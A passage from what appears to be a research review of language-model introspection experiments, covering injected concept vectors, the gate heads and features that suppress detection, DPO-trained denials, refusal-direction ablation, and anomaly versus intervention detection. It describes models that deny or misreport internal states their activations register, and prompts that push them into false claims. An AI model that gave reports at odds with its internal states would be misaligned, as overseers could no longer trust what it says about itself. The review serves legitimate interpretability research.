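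The small difference in size is partly expected, because Zou and colleagues scale every concept vector to the same multiple of the stream's length before injecting it. It is still informative, because the 13 to 28 layers between the injection and the gate heads could have amplified some concepts much more than others. The link between alignment and accuracy is still only a correlation, because nobody has yet changed the alignment of a poorly located concept and checked whether the model then locates it.

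### How far the selection reaches

The accuracy figures describe concepts that Zou and colleagues selected for high accuracy. They screened almost every English word in each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 that the model located best on separate word lists. Even the poorly located concepts had passed a first round that kept only the top 3,000. The accuracy for an ordinary word is probably much lower than 44% to 66%.

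The evidence for the gate heads has a similar problem. Zou and colleagues trained the masks to change how often a model reports a position, then measured that same rate. Tests on new concepts and new words protect against overfitting, but they don't show what the heads normally do. Training for this goal can select any heads that change the answer, including ones that just make the model more likely to answer "none".

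Zou and colleagues also tested only one injection layer and strength per model. All three injections come within the first few layers and are several times as long as the activations they alter. We don't know whether the same heads matter for a weaker disturbance, or for one halfway through the network. Finally, Zou and colleagues didn't examine the MLPs. An MLP at the last token could convert the gate heads' output into a preference for "none", and their swaps wouldn't reveal it.

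### Attention heads or MLPs?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* seems to contradict the findings above. Macar and colleagues found no single head or attention layer that mattered much, while the layer 45 MLP stood out. Still, they describe the role of attention as unclear and think attention layers collectively help carry the signal.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the tests. Zou and colleagues' gate heads also have little effect individually, and in Gemma 3 12B no layer contains more than seven of the 32 heads in either mask. Replacing one attention layer at a time could easily miss the effect of a group spread across layers like this. Router heads would matter little in Macar and colleagues' task, which doesn't ask where the injection occurred.

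The depth of the injection also matters. The gate heads of Gemma 3 12B lie 44% to 58% of the way through the model, which corresponds to layers 27 to 36 in the 27B version. Macar and colleagues' main experiments inject at layer 37, so any equivalent heads would come before the injection. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because replacing single attention layers also made little difference when the injection was at layer 29.

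The position of the disturbance may explain much of the rest, though neither group has tested this. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier word, so attention has to carry the disturbance to the answer position. Macar and colleagues don't say exactly which tokens they inject. If they follow Lindsey and keep injecting through the reply, the disturbance is already present at the answer position, and the MLPs there can respond to it directly.

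The existing evidence is mixed. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, models fine-tuned to report the activation of a single unit at an earlier token also use attention heads to move the value to the end of the prompt, which fits the hypothesis. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected at the last token of the prompt, where nothing needs to be moved, and freezing the later attention outputs still brought detection close to the clean level. Their model had special training and the test covered only three concepts, but the result suggests that attention may do more than move information.

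A direct test would compare two conditions in Gemma 3 27B, using the same concepts, question and injection layer. Researchers would inject only at a word in an earlier turn in one condition, and only at the last token of the prompt in the other. They would measure the yes-no logit difference at the last token, then repeat both conditions while holding that token's attention outputs in all later layers at their clean values.

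In the earlier-word condition, this must eliminate the effect, because the disturbance has no other route to the answer. Only the last-token condition can therefore test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, most of the rise in "yes" should remain in that condition. If the rise disappears, the attention heads must do more than carry the signal from one token to another.

The researchers could then let attention run normally and restore the gate features in the MLPs to their clean values. If this suppressed "yes" in both conditions, attention and MLPs would probably be two stages of one mechanism, with heads delivering the disturbance and MLPs turning it into an answer. If it did so only for the last-token injection, Gemma would have at least two routes from a disturbance to a report.

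## Why do models deny injections that their middle layers register?

Most models answer "no" even when some of their components register an injection. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues picture a network as many circuits that share the same weights. Some circuits make "yes" less likely whether or not there was an injection, others make it more likely either way, and a few make it more likely only after an injection. If so, a model can start reporting injections because the last kind of circuit grew stronger or because the constant bias towards "no" grew weaker. Rewording the prompt, further training and direct changes to the activations can all turn a "no" into a "yes", and in each case it matters which of the two explanations applies.

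### A document that turns "no" into "yes"

The most striking effect of wording comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first described the injection accurately and added nothing else. They then added the document on how a model might access its earlier states. It opens by telling the model that claims about its inability to introspect are incorrect, and it includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table gives the corresponding yes-no logit differences in parentheses:

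| Prompt | P(yes), clean run | P(yes), injected run | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% (−6.2) | 0.3% (−5.8) | 0.4 |
| With the document | 0.8% (−4.8) | 39.9% (−0.4) | 4.4 |

The document raises the clean run by 1.4 logits. If that were its only effect, the injection would still add its usual 0.4 and P(yes) would reach only 1.2%. With the document present, the injection instead adds 4.4 logits. Rounding can't account for the difference, since it only allows the usual figure to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.8.

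However, the document changes the injection too. The researchers add the vector at every token of the first message, document included, so a longer message leaves more altered keys and values for later attention heads to pick up. vgel noted this in the earlier test on the same model and tried filler text of the same length, in mock Latin. These are the results for "cat", again with the shifts worked out from the probabilities:

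| Prompt | P(yes), clean run | P(yes), injected run | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Explanatory document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler text | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

vgel concluded from the probabilities that length alone doesn't explain the document's effect. That is right about the answer, which stays at "no" when mock-Latin filler replaces the explanation. But in logits, the injection has at least as large an effect with the filler as with the explanation. Compared with the filler, the explanation mostly raises the starting point before the injection, by 3.6 logits.

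Content also matters. In the third row, the prompt wrongly stated that the injection was only between the braces of the prewritten reply, and the shift fell by more than half. These results come from one concept, so length may matter less on average across concepts. A cleaner test would keep the document in the prompt but not add the vector to its tokens.

### Vague questions do better than accurate ones

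The full experiment crossed four descriptions of the intervention with six backgrounds. The descriptions were an accurate one, a false one in which the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, a vague one in which they had made a concept more salient, and a poetic one about echoes. The backgrounds were no text, the explanatory document, filler, a poetic text about salience, an upbeat piece on gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

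The vague description did best, with 68% accuracy with no document and 72% to 84% with any of the five documents. The filler document gave the 84%. The accurate description gave between 42% and 70%. Even the false description reached 84% with the explanatory document, so the model doesn't need to be told the truth about what the researchers did.

The vaguely worded question, whether some concept seems "particularly salient to you right now", is also easier to answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose activations still carry "bread" could correctly answer "yes" without any sign that somebody had put the concept there.

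The accuracy score depends on where P(yes) starts as well as how far it shifts. A shift of 4.4 logits gives 70% accuracy if P(yes) starts at 0.8%, but 90% if it starts at 10%. A prompt can therefore raise accuracy just by making the model less certain of its "no" beforehand.

Suggestive wording doesn't always help models report injections. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that described injections as strong associations, or something on the tip of the tongue. In both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, it produced more false positives and fewer detections than their standard prompt.

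Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' two larger models react in yet another way. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy under the accurate description rose from 55% without a document to between 79% and 94% with any document, even one about gardening or in mock Latin. The gain seems to come more from the documents' length than from their content.

In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell to 37.9% with the explanatory document, largely because P(yes) in clean runs rose to 97%. That accuracy implies that P(yes) in injected runs was about 73%, so with the document, the injection made "yes" less likely. Godet's confusion account predicts this when the model starts from a firm "yes", because the disturbance moves P(yes) towards 50%. The account also fits the 75.2% accuracy without the document, since moving a firm "no" to 50% gives 75% accuracy. But a disturbance that strong should also have affected the control questions,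 where the injection made almost no difference, so Llama's results are hard to explain with or without the confusion account.

### The default "no" arrives with preference training

Gemma's base version reports injections about as often in clean runs as in injected ones, so the model must start firmly denying them later in training. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B shows more precisely when these denials start, because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training.

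After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β [(log π(w) − log π₀(w)) − (log π(l) − log π₀(l))]).

π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, π₀ denotes the same probabilities before this stage, and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. At the start, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the log-probability of the preferred reply by 5 and lowering that of the rejected reply by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31. DPO teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce, unlike supervised fine-tuning.

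In OLMo, the base and fine-tuned checkpoints often claimed injections in clean runs and couldn't tell the two kinds of run apart. After DPO, false positives dropped to about 0%, and the model detected a moderate share of injections. Macar and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned checkpoint themselves on 5,000 pairs, changing one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
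|---|---|
| None (published fine-tuned checkpoint) | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without π₀ | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the preferred replies | −13.5 |

The effect comes from the contrast between good and bad replies and hardly depends on their subject. Pairs from any single domain were enough, including code (+8.3) and multilingual text (+14.9). Safety data alone gave the weakest result (+3.8), and leaving it out still gave +11.5. OLMo can evidently acquire this behavior without training on what an AI should say about its internal states.

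Whether DPO teaches the model to detect injections is less clear. The negative scores are a clue, because they mean that injections were already changing the fine-tuned model's answers, only in the wrong direction. (Part of this is an artifact. The judge rejects incoherent replies, which lowers the rate mainly in injected runs.)

Suppose the yes-no difference is +1 in every clean run, and an injection changes it to +4 in half of the runs and −2 in the other half. The model then claims a detection in 100% of clean runs and 50% of injected ones, for a score of −50 points. If training lowers the difference by 2 in every run, clean runs end at −1 and injected ones at +2 or −4. The false positive rate falls to 0% and the detection rate stays at 50%, so the score rises to +50 even though the network responds to injections exactly as before.

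*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found something similar in the same OLMo model. Some of the activations for one sentence were set to zero at random, or random noise was added to them, and the model was asked whether this had happened. Before DPO, the fine-tuned checkpoint answered "yes" more often as the damage increased. DPO made "yes" answers less frequent at every strength of damage, and also on a control question with no correct answer. The paper concludes that DPO made the model more reluctant to say "yes" without making it less sensitive to the damage. Concept vectors may behave differently from random damage, but a general reluctance to say "yes" could explain much of Macar and colleagues' result.

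There is some evidence that post-training does more than this. The gate features, which promote "no" and become less active after an injection, respond much more weakly to injection strength in the base version of Gemma than in the post-trained version. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism. However, they read both versions with a transcoder trained on the post-trained model, which may fit the base model less well. They also found that replacing layers in the base model didn't affect detection, but the base model gave the same answers with and without an injection, so there was no effect to remove.

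DPO can't be the full explanation for Gemma. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base model, the best score was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version.

### A hidden ability or a more assertive style?

Macar and colleagues also raised detection rates without changing the question. At injection strength 2, removing a refusal-associated direction from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injected runs in which Gemma both detected the injection and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Removing refusal directions also helped in four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, though the best gain in OLMo was only 14.6 points. At most settings, removing a random direction did not help.

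Removing the refusal direction may simply have lowered Gemma's threshold for answering "yes". After the removal, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections and had a false positive rate of 7.3%, a gap of 3.1 in log-odds. Its earlier detection rate of 10.8% would be the same distance above a false positive rate of 0.5%, which could easily produce no false positives unless there were many clean runs. If the true rate was around 0.5%, the removal raised the log-odds of "yes" by the same 2.7 in injected and clean runs, and Gemma was just as good at telling them apart before. That would be evidence for a hidden ability, since the refusal direction would have been masking a distinction the network already made.

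A threshold can't explain the second intervention. Macar and colleagues trained a bias vector, a fixed vector present in every run, to make Gemma report injections. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7 points, while false positives stayed at zero. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised false positives too. Because the bias vector is the same in runs with and without an injection, Gemma's own weights must produce the difference in its reports.

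It doesn't follow that Gemma was already using those weights in this way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. A single vector leaves far less room for a new mechanism than fine-tuning does, and the layers that matter for detection stay largely the same. But the route through them changes somewhat, since the bias vector suppresses the main gate feature by itself and more of the effect then passes through layers 58 to 61.

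The side effects also suggest that the bias vector doesn't improve self-knowledge in general. With the vector, Gemma recognized prewritten replies as not its own 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, it acknowledged hints that had changed its answer 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%, and its replies were about half as long. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a more assertive style of reporting that happens to bring out detection. They attribute this style to the training examples, which were short, definite statements that there was or wasn't an injected thought.

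The bias vector seems to make Gemma answer more assertively, and on this one question the assertive answer reflects something real inside the model. Its effect can therefore be a change in both style and ability.

Whether a direction restores a model's ability to report injections or only biases it towards "yes" can even depend on the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, using a direction meant to restore missing reports. The researchers estimated the direction on half of the concepts and added it to the activations for the other half. When the prompt asked for the injected concept first, the models named it correctly again. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the same direction produced more claims of detection but didn't restore correct naming. An experiment with only one of these prompts would have missed this difference.

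A model may fail to report some states even when it isn't suppressing a report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected what they call a pain state, which changed the model's behavior and could still be decoded where the answer formed. After training, the model named the state without error. Without that training, its rate of reporting the state was never more than 2.2 percentage points above that of matched controls, even when it was asked while the state was present. Accurate reports after training are therefore weak evidence that a model was suppressing a report before.

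### Where the denial comes from

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three causes for the loss of the signal in Qwen but test none of them. Post-training may have penalized claims to unusual abilities. Pretraining may have made such claims improbable, for instance because texts about AI assistants rarely describe them as able to introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the network defaults to "no".

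Post-training is the best-supported explanation for these denials, at least for Gemma and OLMo, whose base versions don't firmly answer "no". This also makes unfamiliarity with the question a poor explanation on its own, since the question is unlikely to be more familiar to a base model.

Pretraining is harder to rule out as a cause. A base model may have learned how AI assistants typically talk about themselves, but this would affect its answers only once post-training had made it answer as an assistant. Gemma's behavior in other formats gives this some support. It made false claims when the conversation was between characters called Alice and Bob, or was part of a story. But it made none in plain text without roles, so the assistant role can't be the only thing that prevents false claims.

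It is also unclear what post-training teaches. It may teach a specific habit of denying internal states, as the effect of the refusal direction suggests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that any mention of a model's internals may trigger such a habit, which would explain why vague wording works better in Qwen. They cite the test in which the model picks the injected concept from a list. When paired with the poetic description, the explanatory document led to answers with the least information about the concept (1.21 bits), while the history of human introspection, which never mentions AI, led to answers with the most (1.66 bits).

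Alternatively, post-training could teach a general reluctance to say "yes" to doubtful questions. The OLMo results fit this explanation better, because training pairs about code were enough to produce the effect and "yes" became rarer even on a question with no correct answer. Gemma's gate features also fit it better, because they respond to ordinary uses of "no". The two explanations could both be true of the same model, but the general reluctance seems more likely to account for most of the effect in OLMo.

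Research on denials of consciousness offers only loose guidance, because a question about consciousness is very different from one about an injected vector. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) studied conversations with 115 models. Among conversations that began with a denial, 52.1% had another denial in the third turn if the prompt in between was about consciousness, and 62.8% if it wasn't. So a sensitive subject doesn't always trigger more denial.

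*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that earlier studies show that denial is learned and can be influenced, but not where it originates. It proposes asking the same questions at many checkpoints throughout training and counting the relevant sentences in the training text. For injections, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest first comparing base and post-trained models under their own protocol, which would show whether Qwen's late fall in "yes" exists before post-training.

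### Are Gemma's gates and Qwen's late fall the same thing?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call Gemma's gate features a plausible counterpart to the fall of "yes" they saw in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but they haven't tested whether Qwen has similar features.

The depth of Gemma's gates doesn't match the fall of Qwen's "yes" signal especially well. Gemma's gates lie in layers 45 to 61 of 62, starting about 73% of the way through the network. When an injection suppresses them, the gap between injected and clean runs should begin to grow around there. Qwen's "yes" signal first appears at a similar depth, at about layer 48 of 64 (75%). If Qwen has similar gates, they may therefore have more to do with the rise of "yes" than with its fall. Gates near the very end that an injection doesn't fully suppress could still cause the fall, but most of the gates' push towards "no" would then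 have to be concentrated in the last few layers.

This is easier to check in Gemma, because its gates are already known. Researchers could apply the logit lens to the same injected runs and see whether "yes" also falls in the final layers. If it does, they could turn down only the gates in the last three layers. If those gates are responsible, "yes" should stop falling.

Datta and colleagues found that late layers suppress correct letter counts in both base and instruction-tuned models, whereas Gemma's gates respond only weakly to injections before post-training. This difference is one reason to expect two mechanisms.

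## Do models detect an intervention, or anything unusual?

Researchers have found MLP features and attention heads that respond to an injected vector and move the model's answer towards "yes". They know much less about what else activates these components. If a strange prompt also activates them, a "yes" may only mean that the model has detected something unusual and called it an injected thought because the question mentioned one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised this problem in May 2026 in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

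### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. The second is second-order computation, which means the network has to represent something about its own task-related states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated", and not merely use those states.

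A model can seem to have privileged access to its activations when the text alone would explain its answers. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday ethics into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Llama 3.1 8B did well. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the sentences' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and it matched or beat the model with the same number of examples. The text was therefore enough to predict the labels. Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text is the same with and without the injected vector.

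The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a model's internal state passes a threshold. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the stream (0.5, 2, 1) has a length of 2.29, and injecting the bread vector at strength 2 raises it to 3.35. With a threshold of 3, the rule classifies both runs correctly. At strength 0.5, the stream becomes (1, 2, 0.5), which has the same length as the clean stream, so the rule misses the injection. It would also give a false alarm for any ordinary word with a long vector.

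The rule depends causally on the internal state and can be very accurate, but it measures only length. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model uses this rule or a mechanism that represents the state as altered.

### A prompt that does the pushing

Lindsey's design has normal trials and injected trials. "Someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true on the injected trials and both false on the normal ones, so the answers can't show which of them the model is tracking. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt opens with some twenty sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every reply. The researchers leave the activations alone. The two kinds of detector should now disagree:

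| Trial | Intervention detector | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | no injection | no injection |
| Injected vector | injection | injection |
| Prompt pushes the concept | no injection | injection |

They tested 32 concepts, first with only the two answers in the table and then with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. These are the rates at which four open models answered "injection":

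| Model and options | Normal | Injected | Prompt-pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two options | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, two options | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, two options | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three options | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three options | 28.5% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, three options | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |

With two answer options, Gemma claimed an injection over four times as often after the pushy prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and a fifth model, Qwen3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injections on trials with the pushy prompt. Adding a third option didn't help much. On the pushy-prompt trials, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 72% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 65% and Qwen2.5-72B 100%, compared with 67% for random guessing.

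Llama 3.1 70B's answers seem to carry a little information about the source of the interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity, which is slightly too strong for this model. When it claimed any interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% of the time on prompt-pushed ones. A detector with no information about the source would split its claims the same way on both. The difference is modest, and injected trials varied a lot between concepts.

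A bigger weakness of the test is that the model can read the pushy sentences, so it could recognize a prompt-pushed trial without any access to its activations. Qwen2.5-72B was told it was obsessed with a concept and still called every such trial a control trial, so it may have failed to understand the options. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a model could combine a crude anomaly detector with ordinary reading. It would answer "prompt manipulation" if the text looks suspicious and "injection" if it detects an anomaly without suspicious text. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could pass their test without any second-order representation.

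The injections also differ from those in the circuit work. In these tests, the best injection layer for Gemma was layer 8 with two options and layer 2 with three, while Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37 and got a detection rate of 38.2%. The 10.9% in the table may therefore come from a weaker or different process. Nobody has measured the gate features on prompt-pushed trials.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told their Qwen model a false story about fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of visible clues. The model agreed with this story about as readily as with the truth. They take this as a sign that the model can't determine exactly what they did, which fits an anomaly detector much better than an intervention detector.

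### Detecting without knowing what

If a model detects only that something is unusual, it should often be unable to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found this across 821 concepts. Both models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, defaulted to common, concrete words, especially "apple". Qwen did this most when the vector was injected at layers 20 to 35 at moderately high strengths, where "apple" made up more than 85% of its wrong guesses.

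They also measured how far into the reply each kind of answer came. In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong names first appeared after about 12 words. Correct names first appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. When a language model graded 2,915 partial replies word by word, it was often clear from the first token whether the reply would claim a detection.

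Models report detection before naming the concept partly because the question puts detection first. In the stock reply "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The injected thought is about apple", the name is the twelfth word, so wrong guesses appear about as early as the grammar allows. Correct names come later, which is more informative. By the fortieth word, the vector has been steering the reply for some time, and the model may be picking up the concept from its own text, which would fail Lindsey's internality condition.

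One explanation for the "apple" guesses is that the model has no information about the concept and defaults to the most probable word. To check this, Lederman and Mahowald gave both models 80 short prompts without any injection. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 96.9% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% for "Pick a random word" and below 0.01% for "What word are you thinking of?", which is arguably closest to the question about injected thoughts. The explanation fails for Llama, which gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word, even though "apple" made up 21.3% of its wrong guesses.

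The question itself may influence which concept a model names. Lindsey mentions that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it falsely claimed an injection in clean runs. Gemma also reported apples in clean runs when the prompt said "Trial 30". So "apple" seems to be a common default guess for the subject of an injected thought, even in models that don't favor the word elsewhere.

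### Random vectors

In most tests, models respond to concept vectors but not to random vectors of the same length. An anomaly detector that responds to any large disturbance should respond to both. In the smaller Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

Lindsey found a weaker version of the same difference in Claude Opus 4.1. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model noticed only 9 of 100. With concept vectors, the model succeeded about 20% of the time at strength 2, even though it also had to name the concept, which it didn't have to do for random vectors.

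Zou and colleagues ran the largest test, with 600 random directions per model in their task with ten words. They matched the length of the concept injections and used each direction at every position in 30 word lists, for a total of 180,000 runs per model:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any position, clean runs | 3.33% | 30.00% | 6.67% |
| Any position, random vector | 3.37% | 24.90% | 4.59% |
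| Right position, random vector | 0.84% | 6.71% | 0.00% |
| Right position if the vector had no effect on the choice | 0.34% | 2.49% | 0.46% |

The models named the right position less often than the 10% expected from guessing, and random vectors didn't make them report a change more often. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. They say the mechanism responds to what was injected, "not merely *that* something was".

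But 10% is the wrong comparison for accuracy, because the models mostly answered "none". The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows the accuracy expected if each model named a position as often as it did but the vector didn't influence which one. The vector was at each position equally often, so a tenth of the named positions would then be right. Qwen and Llama were right about two and a half times as often as that, while Gemma was almost never right, as if the random vector made it avoid the altered word. Random vectors therefore affect which position the models name, but don't make them more likely to report a change.

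The comparison with concept vectors is also uneven, because Zou and colleagues had screened their concepts for high accuracy, but not the random directions. On the concepts that Qwen located poorly, its accuracy was 1.7%, not far above its 0.84% on random vectors. The gap between poorly located concepts and random vectors remained large for Llama (21.0% against 6.7%) and Gemma (18.3% against 0%). So at least in Qwen, the results may reflect a difference between a few especially noticeable directions and all others, rather than between concepts and noise.

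The random vectors rule out the length rule for these models. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the residual stream, so adding one α times as long as the stream multiplies the stream's length by about √(1 + α²). At the strengths used here, the altered word's stream became 3.2 times its normal length in Qwen, 6.1 times in Llama and 5.1 times in Gemma. Concept vectors of the same size would have made it 2 to 4, 5 to 7 and 4 to 6 times as long, respectively, depending on their direction. A model that relied on length should therefore have reported many of the random vectors.

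### What kind of unusual?

Lindsey suggests that a detector might respond only to unusual activity along certain directions, which is geometrically plausible. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 64 typically has a component of only about 1 along any particular direction. A concept vector of the same length at a 60-degree angle to that direction has a component of 32. If an MLP feature activates only when this component exceeds 5, the concept vector activates it and the random vector usually doesn't, although both change the stream by the same amount. A much longer random vector would start to activate such features, as Lindsey's result suggests.

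This also fits the circuit in Gemma 3 27B. Ordinary features for subjects such as geology or food help suppress the gates in that circuit, perhaps only because those features are active out of context.

A detector of this kind would often fail to name the concept. In the toy gate with two inputs A and B, the gate falls from 10 to 2 if either input reaches 4. The gate's value therefore shows that something happened, but not which input caused it. In the same way, a detector can respond to some injections and not others, yet give the model almost no information about the content. This would reconcile two results. Zou and colleagues claim that the mechanism depends on what researchers inject, while Lederman and Mahowald find that detection is content-agnostic.

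Lindsey found that Claude detected a concept vector subtracted at strength 4 about as well as one that was added. The words Claude then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. The negative of the "bread" vector has no obvious meaning, but it lies along a line that the network uses, so it could switch off features that should be active or switch on features that respond to the opposite direction.

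The best guess is that models detect strong activity that lies along directions they normally use but doesn't fit the context. The pushy prompts could produce such activity, since they make a concept far more active than a question about experiments calls for. Simply writing a concept's name into the word list rarely led to a report, but that result is hard to interpret. The ten words in the list are already unrelated, so one more unrelated word doesn't stand out.

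A better control than random noise would be the sum of vectors for several unrelated features, such as geology, legal language and rhymes. It would activate features that the network uses but have no single meaning. If models reported such mixtures as readily as "bread", the detector wouldn't need a coherent concept. If they ignored the mixtures, the detector would have to be more selective than this account suggests.

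The result can also depend on the question, since OLMo-3.1-32B did respond to random noise before preference training when researchers asked specifically about noise.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Zou and colleagues reply to the anomaly objection by arguing that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection, rather than an alternative to it. In their view, a model that detects a change inside the network can meet Lindsey's four conditions for introspection if its report depends on that change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and involves more than putting the change directly into words.

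Lindsey says that the internal recognition he requires need not capture the whole injected thought and might represent only that the thought was unusual in its context. Under that definition, a model that answers "yes" because its state is unusual could pass, even if it can't distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues object that the phrase "introspective awareness" invites a stronger reading, and that the experiments don't support the claim that models track interventions as such. They don't claim that Lindsey intended the stronger reading.

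Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by calling the ability "intervention reporting" and saying they don't claim second-order monitoring. Even this name is slightly too strong, given how their model responded to the false story about fine-tuning.

Whether an anomaly detector counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined, so another experiment won't settle it. Several other disputes are factual. Three groups found in tests with random vectors that models don't respond equally to all large disturbances. It is less certain whether models can distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. They mostly failed when asked to, but the test depended on how well they understood the options and covered only a few injection settings.

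The ability to name the source of a disturbance is different from second-order computation. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. It could also recognize the typical signature of an injected vector by a simple first-order rule.

### What a circuit diagram can add

Behavioral tests can't easily distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers, but a circuit diagram might. Researchers could give Gemma 3 27B the pushy prompts and record its gate features at the last token. If the same carriers suppressed the same gates as after an injection, the model would have one detector for both. If the prompts produced a "yes" in some other way, it would have two mechanisms. Researchers could then test whether the gates cause the answer by copying their values from a run with a pushy prompt into a normal run.

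A diagram of this kind shows that one component's activity changes another's and eventually the answer, but not that any component represents the network's own state. Singh and colleagues compare this with the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends reliably with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains little unless the system uses it to stand in for temperature. Philosophers also disagree about what makes one state a representation of another, so even a complete diagram might not settle the question.

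Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would make the stronger reading more plausible. A component that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Its response should be separable from any simple cue, such as length. And the rest of the network should use its signal as information about the model's own processing, for example to express more doubt or correct an answer.

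The first of these remains open, since nobody has compared the same gates under injections, noise and strange prompts. On the second, the random vectors have ruled out length but not other cues. The third currently looks weakest. Gemma's strongest gate also helps to produce an emphatic "no" in ordinary text, so it doesn't seem specific to self-monitoring. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a smaller Gemma model to detect injections, it became more likely to give the wrong answers that the vectors pushed it towards.

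## Do signals that nobody injected reach the output in the same way?

In ordinary use, nobody adds vectors to a model's activations, but a model could still usefully report that it doesn't know an answer, that its last answer was probably wrong, or that it said something it didn't mean to. Researchers have traced internal signals for some of these, using methods similar to those in the injection experiments.

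### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word "bread" relies on prefilling, which lets users write the beginning of Claude's reply. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the unrelated word as its answer. Claude can then call the word an accident without any injection, because the mismatch is in the text.

For the same reason, the model could find the mismatch just by rereading. Injecting the matching concept before the word tests whether the model also draws on its earlier activations. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the vector after the word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect, so a general push towards accepting "bread" can't explain the result.

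The best layer was slightly over halfway through the network. Injection at two thirds of the depth, which worked best for injected thoughts, was ineffective here. In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept vector at the tokens of a sentence and asked Opus 4.1 either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. The model could do both, and the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through. Concept vectors therefore seem adequate at that depth, and later attention heads can evidently fetch the concept from earlier tokens, but the check on intended words doesn't seem to use those heads.

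Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" perform this check. Their query would represent the word in the reply, and their key would represent what the model had been about to say. He didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that adding "bread" to the model's activations may make the earlier sentence seem to be about bread, so a model that reread it would find "bread" a natural answer. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because the experiment with the two questions shows that a model can copy a sentence correctly while an injected concept is present at the same tokens.

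### A refusal that familiar names switch off

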